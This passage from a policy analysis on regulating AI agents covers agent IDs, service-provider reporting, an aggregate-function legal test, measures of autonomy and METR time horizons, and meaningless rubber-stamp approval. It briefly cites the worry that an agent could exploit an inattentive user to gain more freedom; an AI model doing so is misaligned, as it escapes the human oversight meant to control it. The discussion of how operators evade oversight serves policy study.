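| Payment firm | The payer's identity, the recipient, the amount and the date | The reason for the payment, and how it fits with other actions |
| Cloud host | Who rents the computers, how long they run and how much data they send | What the software is doing, unless the host inspects it |

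The model provider usually has the best view of the system, because an ordinary agent loop copies the goal and recent results into each prompt. It sees much less if each call contains one small step, or if the operator uses several providers. Even with the full text, it would have trouble checking the last condition of the sample rule, because an order for 40 blue mugs reads the same whether the code sends it at once or shows it to a manager first.

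Actions become harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. According to Cerbos' *Authorization for AI agents*, today's logs record that an account did something, but not which person authorised it or for what purpose. Cerbos sells software for controlling such permissions, so it has an interest in the problem, but its description fits the contract group well. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a related point about EU law, describing an amplified information gap between those who supply models, those who build systems and those who use them. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring, a standard remedy when one person acts for another, may not work well for AI agents, which act very fast and make decisions that people cannot interpret.

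### Identifiers for agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared technical systems that would help outsiders deal with agents, much as number plates and traffic lights help people deal with drivers. Three of their proposals would help to establish who is responsible:

- **Identity binding** checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions.
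- **Certification** supports claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy its user has authorised.
- **An agent ID** identifies a particular running agent and holds information about it, including its certificates.

If the online shop's system had an agent ID and presented it with every request, an investigator could connect a prompt at the model provider with an email and a payment a minute later. The ID would also lead to the firm responsible. In the contract group, the records of all four firms could show that they were working on the same task. Outside companies cannot see whether a system must get approval for purchases. A certificate could state this, although somebody would have to check that the system stopped and waited for approval.

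How much an agent's ID reveals depends on what counts as one agent. Chan and colleagues define an agent "instance" by features such as its history of interactions, its tools and its memory. An ID that lasted for one session would have given Carlini's compiler project nearly 2,000 identities. If the ID stayed with the project's stored files, investigators could see one continuing project. A lawmaker who wanted to stop operators from dividing a year's work into daily runs would therefore need IDs that stay with the stored files from one run to the next.

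Many services require users to log in, but some collect only a pseudonym, and Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for agents dealing with one another. Labels attached to an agent's messages can also get lost or removed. Agent IDs work only if other parties recognise them, so the benefits would be small until many companies adopted them. Companies could encourage adoption by declining to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as web browsers warn people about unencrypted sites.

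In the open market, IDs would make chains of purchases easier to trace and help an injured person find the contributors, but they would not give those contributors a common purpose or put anyone in charge.

### A counterpart to bank reports

Banks report large cash transactions and suspicious ones, and a central office can combine reports from different banks. To do the same for AI services, lawmakers would have to decide what triggers a report, what goes into it, how companies verify their customers and who receives the reports.

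A report based on suspicion would suit AI better than one based on a threshold, since calls to services have no common unit like the dollar. The company would also need guidance on what counts as suspicious, because an account that makes calls day and night for months could belong to the single operator or to the harmless invoice workflow.

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* illustrates what records might need to contain with the example of an agent that issues a refund. The company may later need to show which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but this requirement does not create an office to collect them and match records across companies. A reporting system would need such an office, which could perhaps use agent IDs to link the records.

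The loss of privacy would be much greater than in banking. A cash report contains little more than names, an amount and a date. An agent's prompts may include staff records, customers' addresses and emails from suppliers who have never heard of the model provider. They may also include trade secrets, such as a firm's prices, its plans and the instructions that make its system work better than a rival's. Some model providers sell products that compete with their customers' products, so firms have another reason to object to closer inspection. Storing the records would add expense, and Hacker and Holweg doubt that logging every step of an agent's work would be sustainable.

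A lawmaker could reduce these drawbacks by limiting routine reports to the account, the period and the kinds of tools involved, and by requiring a court order for the prompts. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest letting only authorised parties see who is behind an agent, or having a system confirm only that a real person is responsible. But such a limited report would contain little to distinguish a harmless workflow from a forbidden agent, so it could lead to the same mistakes as the seizures from small businesses.

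### Models that run locally

Reporting by model providers would not cover an operator who runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download and run on their own computers. The developer then receives no prompts and has no account to suspend. If the operator owns the computers, no cloud host is involved either. The operator controls the software, so it decides whether the system carries an agent ID.

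Operators have ordinary reasons to use a local model, including privacy and cost. Hacker and Holweg note that small, specialised models can make agent systems cheaper, and that some fall below the thresholds for the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. A lawmaker therefore could not treat the use of a local model as evidence of evasion.

Even if the model ran locally, the online shop would still need a bank, an email service and suppliers, so some of its activity would be visible to them. A duty on those companies to identify agents could cover some local systems when they act on the world. The companies would still have trouble recognising a program that used its owner's ordinary account, and they would see its actions but not its goal. The bank might learn that a program had paid for 40 blue mugs, but not that the same program was selling travel guides through an account at another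 bank.

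## Would a test of combined function work for AI agents?

Tax, banking, securities and patent law each deal with part of the problem that splitting creates. A lawmaker could combine their methods into an aggregate-function test for AI that would judge connected parts by what they do together, whatever the status of each part. The version below would enforce the sample rule. It is also an illustration, and a legislature would have to choose its own numbers.

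### A candidate test

| Part of the test | Candidate wording | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One assembly | Services count as one assembly if most calls to them would be pointless without the others. | The interdependence test in tax law |
| Who operates it | The operator is whoever directs or controls the assembly, alone or jointly. | The 2015 *Akamai* ruling and the "group of persons" in US exchange law |
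| Functions | Four functions matter: acting without effective human decisions, choosing subgoals, acting in several unrelated fields, and controlling money or accounts. | The 1987 definition of a bank and the SCHUFA ruling |
| Threshold | The law presumes a breach if most consequential acts go ahead for more than seven days without an effective human decision, and the assembly has at least two of the other three functions. | The Digital Markets Act |
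| Safe harbour | An assembly is lawful if a person fixed the order of its steps and it does one job, unless it is part of a plan to evade the ban. | The SEC's Rule 152 |
| Purpose | A regulator can order changes without proving purpose. A criminal conviction requires proof that the operator meant to evade the ban or defied an order. | *Akamai* for the order, the structuring offence for the crime |
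| Who decides | The regulator decides after an independent panel gives its opinion, and a court hears appeals. Firms can ask for a ruling before use. | The UK's general anti-abuse rule and advance tax rulings |

Of the three step-transaction tests, interdependence fits best, because an agent loop's stored state shows how its calls depend on one another. That dependence continues overnight, so an operator could not divide a year's work into 365 systems by restarting the software every morning.

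The operator might instead replace one general system with ten narrow ones, each in its own field. If a planning program moved money and tasks among them, their calls would still depend on one another and they would still be one assembly. If nothing connected them, the operator would have to do the coordinating itself, which is roughly what the sample rule is meant to achieve.

The four functions follow the words of the sample rule. Acting without effective human decisions corresponds to "long periods without human approval", choosing subgoals to "open-ended goals", and working in unrelated fields to "many fields". Control of money and accounts is the clearest example of "consequential acts". The candidate test always requires the first function because an operator would most want to keep it.

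A ban that covered only systems with all four functions would repeat the mistake of the 1970 banking law. Suppose a firm would lose $100,000 a year by putting people back in charge of its system's decisions, $60,000 by writing the subgoals itself, $30,000 by keeping the system away from money and $5,000 by limiting it to one field. The firm could escape the ban for $5,000 a year by limiting the system to one field. To escape the candidate test, it would have to restore human decisions or give up two of the other functions, which would cost at least $35,000 a year. In general, escaping the candidate test costs min(c_t, c₁ + c₂), where c_t is the cost of restoring human decisions and c₁ and c₂ are the two smallest of the other costs. This is never less than the cost of escaping the four-function ban.

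The threshold only creates a presumption. As under the Digital Markets Act, the operator can show that its system does not fit the sample rule, and the regulator can pursue a system that stops for an hour every six days. The safe harbour is narrow so that it does not become a loophole like the exemption for industrial banks.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) lists four signs of increasing agency. One of them, underspecification, helps to explain which systems deserve the safe harbour. It is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. The others are acting on the world without a human in between, working towards a measurable objective, and planning over long periods. Chan and colleagues note that many factory robots run for long periods without a human operator but affect only the product in front of them,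 so they have autonomy without agency. The invoice workflow is similar, because a programmer decided the order of its steps.

### Probes and action counts

A regulator would need evidence about how an assembly behaves. Researchers have proposed several measures of agency and autonomy, but they do not agree on what they are measuring. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent and no standard set of methods for evaluating its characteristics. OpenAI stresses that agents do tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools.

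*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring agency inside the model. It divides agency into preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences from task to task), independent operation (continuing without asking a person) and goal persistence (pursuing a goal despite obstacles). Developers would train a probe for each property, a simple formula that estimates it from the numbers inside a neural network as it runs. A second probe would change the property. If *h* is the network's internal state at one layer and *v* is the direction associated with persistence, for example, the software would replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, adjusting α until the first probe's reading matched a chosen target between −1 and 1. Regulators could then set limits on agency.

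Boddy and Joseph say that their approach still needs testing. Even if it worked, it would measure only a single model, and a model with a very low persistence score could still run the online shop for six months if the glue code repeated the goal in every prompt. A customer who rents a model also usually cannot see inside it.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, would instead limit how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. He reasons that if experience shows that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, then sequences of *T* actions should carry low risk, so agents may take *T* in a row. The count could include only actions with outside effects, such as requests to another company's system, and not internal reasoning. A developer would tell the regulator which actions the agent may take, what its limit is, how actions are counted, and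 what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

Osogami's proposal can apply to an assembly. It represents several agents' work as a graph of connected actions and limits the size of the graph. A central controller could track the graph's size, but agents without one would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that come to collaborate by chance, which could happen in the open market.

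However, counting actions does not separate the sample arrangements well. The invoice workflow might make 5,000 payments in a row, while a general system could open an account, borrow money and sign a lease in three actions. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk, but argues that longer sequences include more dangerous possibilities. Developers would also define what counts as an action, so they could treat paying 50 suppliers as one action unless the regulator objected.

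### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. The user directs the work at level 1, shares it with the agent at level 2, gives advice at level 3, approves certain steps at level 4, and can only watch or press an emergency off-switch at level 5. Autonomy on this scale is a design choice, so a very capable agent can be at a low level if it must consult its user before each action.

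Feng and his co-authors propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. An outside body would test the agent with a person available to help. The person would give no help at first, then more and more until the agent passed its tasks. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it after changing any of them.

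These levels come close to the sample rule's main condition, but Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In the contract group, the planning firm's software sends requests to the other services. Each of those services could accurately be certified at level 1 because the software directs its work, even though no person does. A lawmaker who used the scale would have to require certification of the whole assembly and count only people as users.

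A statute would also have to specify which scale it used, because level 4 means different things on different scales. On Feng's scale, level 4 still includes a person who approves. At level 4 in *Soei* (2026), a proposal for AI programming agents, the agent can release software unattended within a set policy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for large companies, rates what an agent can do separately from what it may do, and level 4 on its capability scale describes an agent with advanced reasoning and planning. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's levels and cites the numbered levels for self-driving cars as an example of a scale on which regulation can be based. But cars are an easier case because driving is one task and everyone knows what it means for a person to take the wheel.

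### Reading the glue code

The method in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, by Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), is the closest to what the candidate test needs, because it rates the software that connects the parts. It scores this code at one of three levels on each of five attributes: the actions the code allows, the environment it can reach, whether the order of steps is fixed, how much it consults a person, and how well someone can monitor it.

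Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, a free toolkit for connecting AI agents. They gave seven the highest autonomy rating for human involvement, the rating for agents that never consult the user. Their overall agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most, at 0.67, on how fixed the order of steps was, which is also the question in the safe harbour. They agreed least, at 0.30, on which actions the software allowed, partly because developers can add their own tools.

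Code inspection could support an advance ruling, since nobody has to run the system. But inspection cannot show how people and the system behave in use. In the contract group, a regulator would also have to collect code from several firms. Ten applications are too few to show that the method would work for ordinary business software.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is a better-known number, but it fits the sample rule poorly because it measures what a system can do, while the rule depends on what the operator lets it do. The horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. A system with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in one hour. The invoice workflow could run for years using models with short horizons, and a highly capable model might wait for approval at every step.

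The number also doesn't describe assemblies in general. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers publicly available models, tested with METR's own surrounding software. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of its tasks involved other autonomous agents, so the scores would be weak evidence about the contract group. He also objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the human comparison group is small.

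METR has had trouble measuring the strongest models. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would take on them. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. In May 2026, METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

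METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The title of the update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model that can complete tasks a quarter as long as a legal limit would reach the limit in about seven months.

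Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work requiring judgment, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks agents can complete in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. An AI system running a business needs judgment, so its time horizon in practice could be well below its benchmark score.

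Measurement error matters for any fixed legal limit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 16 hours could therefore mean a true horizon of anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that improving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's numbers are useful for tracking progress, but a court could not base a conviction on them.

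| Measure | What it measures | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Agency probes | Patterns inside a neural network | One model |
| Action counts | Consecutive actions without a person | An agent, or an assembly if someone can see all its actions |
| Levels of autonomy | The user's role | An agent in a particular setting, whose user may be software |
| Code inspection | What the surrounding software permits | An assembly whose code is available |
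| Time horizons | Difficulty of the tasks a system can complete | A model with the tester's software |

### The four arrangements under the test

| Arrangement | One assembly? | Acts for over seven days without effective decisions? | Other functions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice workflow | Yes | Yes, for bills that match | Money | Lawful, and inside the safe harbour |
| Single operator | Yes | Yes | Subgoals, several fields, money | Presumed breach |
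| Contract group | Yes, if the records show that the calls depend on one another | Yes | All three, divided among the firms | Presumed breach by the firm in control, or by all if they share control |
| Open market | No, because each order is useful alone | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider | Outside the test, unless one participant runs an assembly of its own |

Whether the test covers the contract group depends on evidence spread across several firms. The planning firm is the most likely to be in control. If no firm makes the final decisions, the regulator would need the kind of evidence that FinCEN uses for commonly owned companies. The open market remains outside the test, however capable it becomes.

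Carlini's compiler project comes close to the limit. It ran for two weeks and the copies of Claude chose their own tasks, so it had two of the four functions. The test would still permit it, because it worked in one field and had no control over money.

The candidate test does less well with an ordinary customer service agent. Suppose a retailer's agent reads complaints, decides how to investigate each one and issues refunds for months without approval. It controls money and arguably chooses its own subgoals, so the presumption applies, even though the agent works in one field and the sample rule does not forbid it. The retailer would have to apply for a ruling or rebut the presumption. Making several fields a fixed requirement would spare the retailer, but it would also let the operator of a general system escape the test by narrowing that system, which would cost $5,000 in the earlier example.

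### A million assemblies

Even an accurate test would produce many false alarms if a regulator applied it to every assembly, because prohibited assemblies would probably be rare. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 assemblies, of which 100 break the ban, and a test catches 95% of the prohibited ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would find 95 prohibited assemblies and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct.

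If a share *p* of assemblies break the ban, and the test catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the lawful ones, the proportion of alarms that are correct is *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For half of the alarms to be correct in this example, the test could wrongly flag only about one lawful assembly in 10,500.

| Assemblies tested | Prohibited | Share of lawful ones flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
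|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |

If each alarm took 40 hours to investigate, the alarms in the first row would occupy about 200 investigators for a year. Investigators under pressure might settle for quick orders against easy targets, as IRS investigators did in the structuring cases that the 2017 audit examined.

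The last row is more realistic for a regulator with a limited budget. Such a regulator would use the test only after something else had raised suspicion, such as a complaint, an injury or an account opened under a false name. The safe harbour would already have removed most ordinary automation. The remaining assemblies would be harder to judge than average, so the error rate might rise above 1%. Some prohibited systems would also never give anyone a reason to complain. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody knows how many assemblies exist or how accurate such a test would be.

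### Can a court measure something without a unit?

Calls to AI services have no common unit. This is a serious objection to an aggregation rule but a weaker one to the candidate test, which counts days and uses three yes-or-no questions instead of adding up calls. The question about unrelated fields is the least precise. A statute could define fields by the industry codes that governments use for economic statistics, under which selling mugs and publishing travel guides are different activities. Operators would then look for activities that share a code, so the codes should be evidence but not decisive.

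A second difficulty is that a system's abilities depend heavily on its software, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. This is a good reason not to certify a model as harmless in every use. The candidate test avoids part of the problem because it judges the assembly by what it has done, including how long it acted without a person. But for the same reason, the test cannot support a ruling on an assembly that has not yet been used.

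An advance ruling would therefore have to describe the system it covers. If it covered a particular model, it might lapse every few months as the provider released new versions. A ruling based on permissions would last longer because it would remain accurate after the retailer changed models. It could state that the system may refund up to $50 per order and needs a person's approval for any other action. The regulator would still have to check that the software enforced these limits, since a model can more easily exceed limits set only in its prompt.

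### Approval without reading

The simplest way to evade a requirement for human approval is to hire someone to click "approve". If the online shop's system proposes 2,000 acts a day and one employee reviews them all in eight hours, she has 14.4 seconds for each. Feng and colleagues call this "meaningless rubber stamping" and also worry that a badly behaved agent could exploit an inattentive user to gain more freedom.

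Software can make human approval even less meaningful. Cihon and colleagues explain that an AutoGen agent can be set to ask for human input after every step, but a developer can also give it an automatic reply, so that it continues after a delay if nobody answers. A program may also consult a person at the start while a group of other agents does the work unobserved. An inspector who checked the code only for human involvement would approve both designs.

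The candidate test includes the word "effective" so that an operator could not rely on a formal right to refuse, as banks did with their right to delay withdrawals from NOW accounts. A court could apply the word by asking how often the shop's employee rejected or changed a proposal, just as the EU judges in the SCHUFA case relied on how often the bank followed a low score.

A low rejection rate would not prove that the employee is approving proposals without reading them, because a good system may make few bad ones. The regulator could require the operator to let an outside auditor mix in a few deliberately bad proposals, such as an order at ten times the usual price. An outside auditor would have to do this because the operator could warn the employee. An employee who read a random half of the proposals would catch all of ten planted errors in only about one test in 1,000 (0.5^10 = 1/1,024).

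The test should also allow approval in batches. An employee who approves up to 200 mugs this month at no more than $4 each has made a real decision, probably a better one than she would make by clicking on 40 separate orders. But if she approves "whatever increases profit this quarter", she has not decided on any act, because she cannot foresee what the acts will be. Operators might still add hundreds of trivial purchases for people to approve, so that most acts counted as approved. Weighting purchases by value would prevent this, but there is no equivalent for emails or contracts.

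### Rules, standards and punishment

Terms such as "effective" and "control" let courts respond to evasion, but they leave firms less certain of the law. Louis Kaplow's article *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) offers a way to decide how precise a law should be. It distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because the limit is set before anyone drives, while a ban on excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive.

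A rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply, because people need less legal advice and courts have less to work out. A rule is therefore more worthwhile the more often the conduct occurs. Suppose a precise safe harbour for routine workflows costs $20 million to draft and saves each firm $500 in legal advice. It would pay for itself once 40,000 firms used it. An equally precise definition of every prohibited assembly would cost more to write and might apply to only 100 cases, each built differently.

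This supports the candidate test's division between a precise safe harbour and a broader ban. Firms between the two, such as the retailer with the refund agent, would still bear the cost. Kaplow also noted that a court's decision under a standard can work like a rule in later cases, so the regulator would reduce the uncertainty by publishing its rulings.

A rule must be clearer to justify punishment than to justify an order to change a system. US courts refuse to enforce criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they forbid or that officials can enforce them arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law for vagueness. The sample rule by itself would be vulnerable to the same challenge because it does not define "long" or "consequential".

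The candidate test would reduce the danger by reserving prison for defying an order that described the assembly and told the operator what to change, and for deliberate evasion. To show evasion, prosecutors would have to prove, for example, that the firms divided the work to avoid the ban and not for ordinary business reasons. Requiring intent helps with vagueness but may not cure it, since someone can intend to stay just outside a limit that nobody can locate.

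The compromise protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also lets an operator whose intent cannot be proved run a forbidden system until the regulator finds it. That may be acceptable for an online shop, but much less so for a system that could do irreversible damage within days, the danger that worries Bengio, Aguirre and Osogami.

### Restricting models or compute instead

A lawmaker worried about that danger could restrict the components used in assemblies. If no sufficiently capable model were available, an operator could not build a dangerous agent, whatever glue code it wrote. Carlini's loop, for example, achieved little with most earlier versions of Claude. The restriction would also apply before any harm occurred, and to a small number of companies. Regulators would not need to read the records of thousands of businesses or decide whether a person had really approved a payment.

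Training compute is the usual measure because people can estimate it in advance. Osogami describes a rule of thumb that training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of training tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so by this rule its training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly four times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Osogami considers training compute a fairly reliable guide to the performance of most existing language models and would keep it as one part of regulation.

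He argues that it misses systems that become capable by computing more while they work. It also misses much of the capability that an assembly adds. For example, a cap on large models would not have stopped the million-step puzzle experiment, although running a business is much harder than solving that puzzle.

Limiting compute during use would be harder to enforce, for reasons Osogami sets out:

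- Researchers know less about how performance grows with computing during use than with computing during training.
- Several operators can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other.
- One run can save its results for another, so it is unclear what a single run is.
- Some agents may keep learning while they work, which removes the distinction between training and use.

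The third reason is about how an agent loop works. A limit on each call would have almost no effect on the online shop, because its calls are short and it keeps its memory in a file.

Any numerical cap also needs updating, because new training methods may achieve the same ability with less computation. Nvidia's response to the chip rules, including the limit on performance density, showed that designers can keep products just within a limit. A new limit would not remove published models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, from people's computers.

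The largest burden would fall on people who never build an agent. A model that could run a general business system could also help a doctor check a diagnosis or a small firm translate its contracts, and a cap low enough to prevent the first use would also prevent the others. Someone who considers the danger remote would find that loss too great, while someone who expects irreversible harm from the first undetected system would probably accept it.
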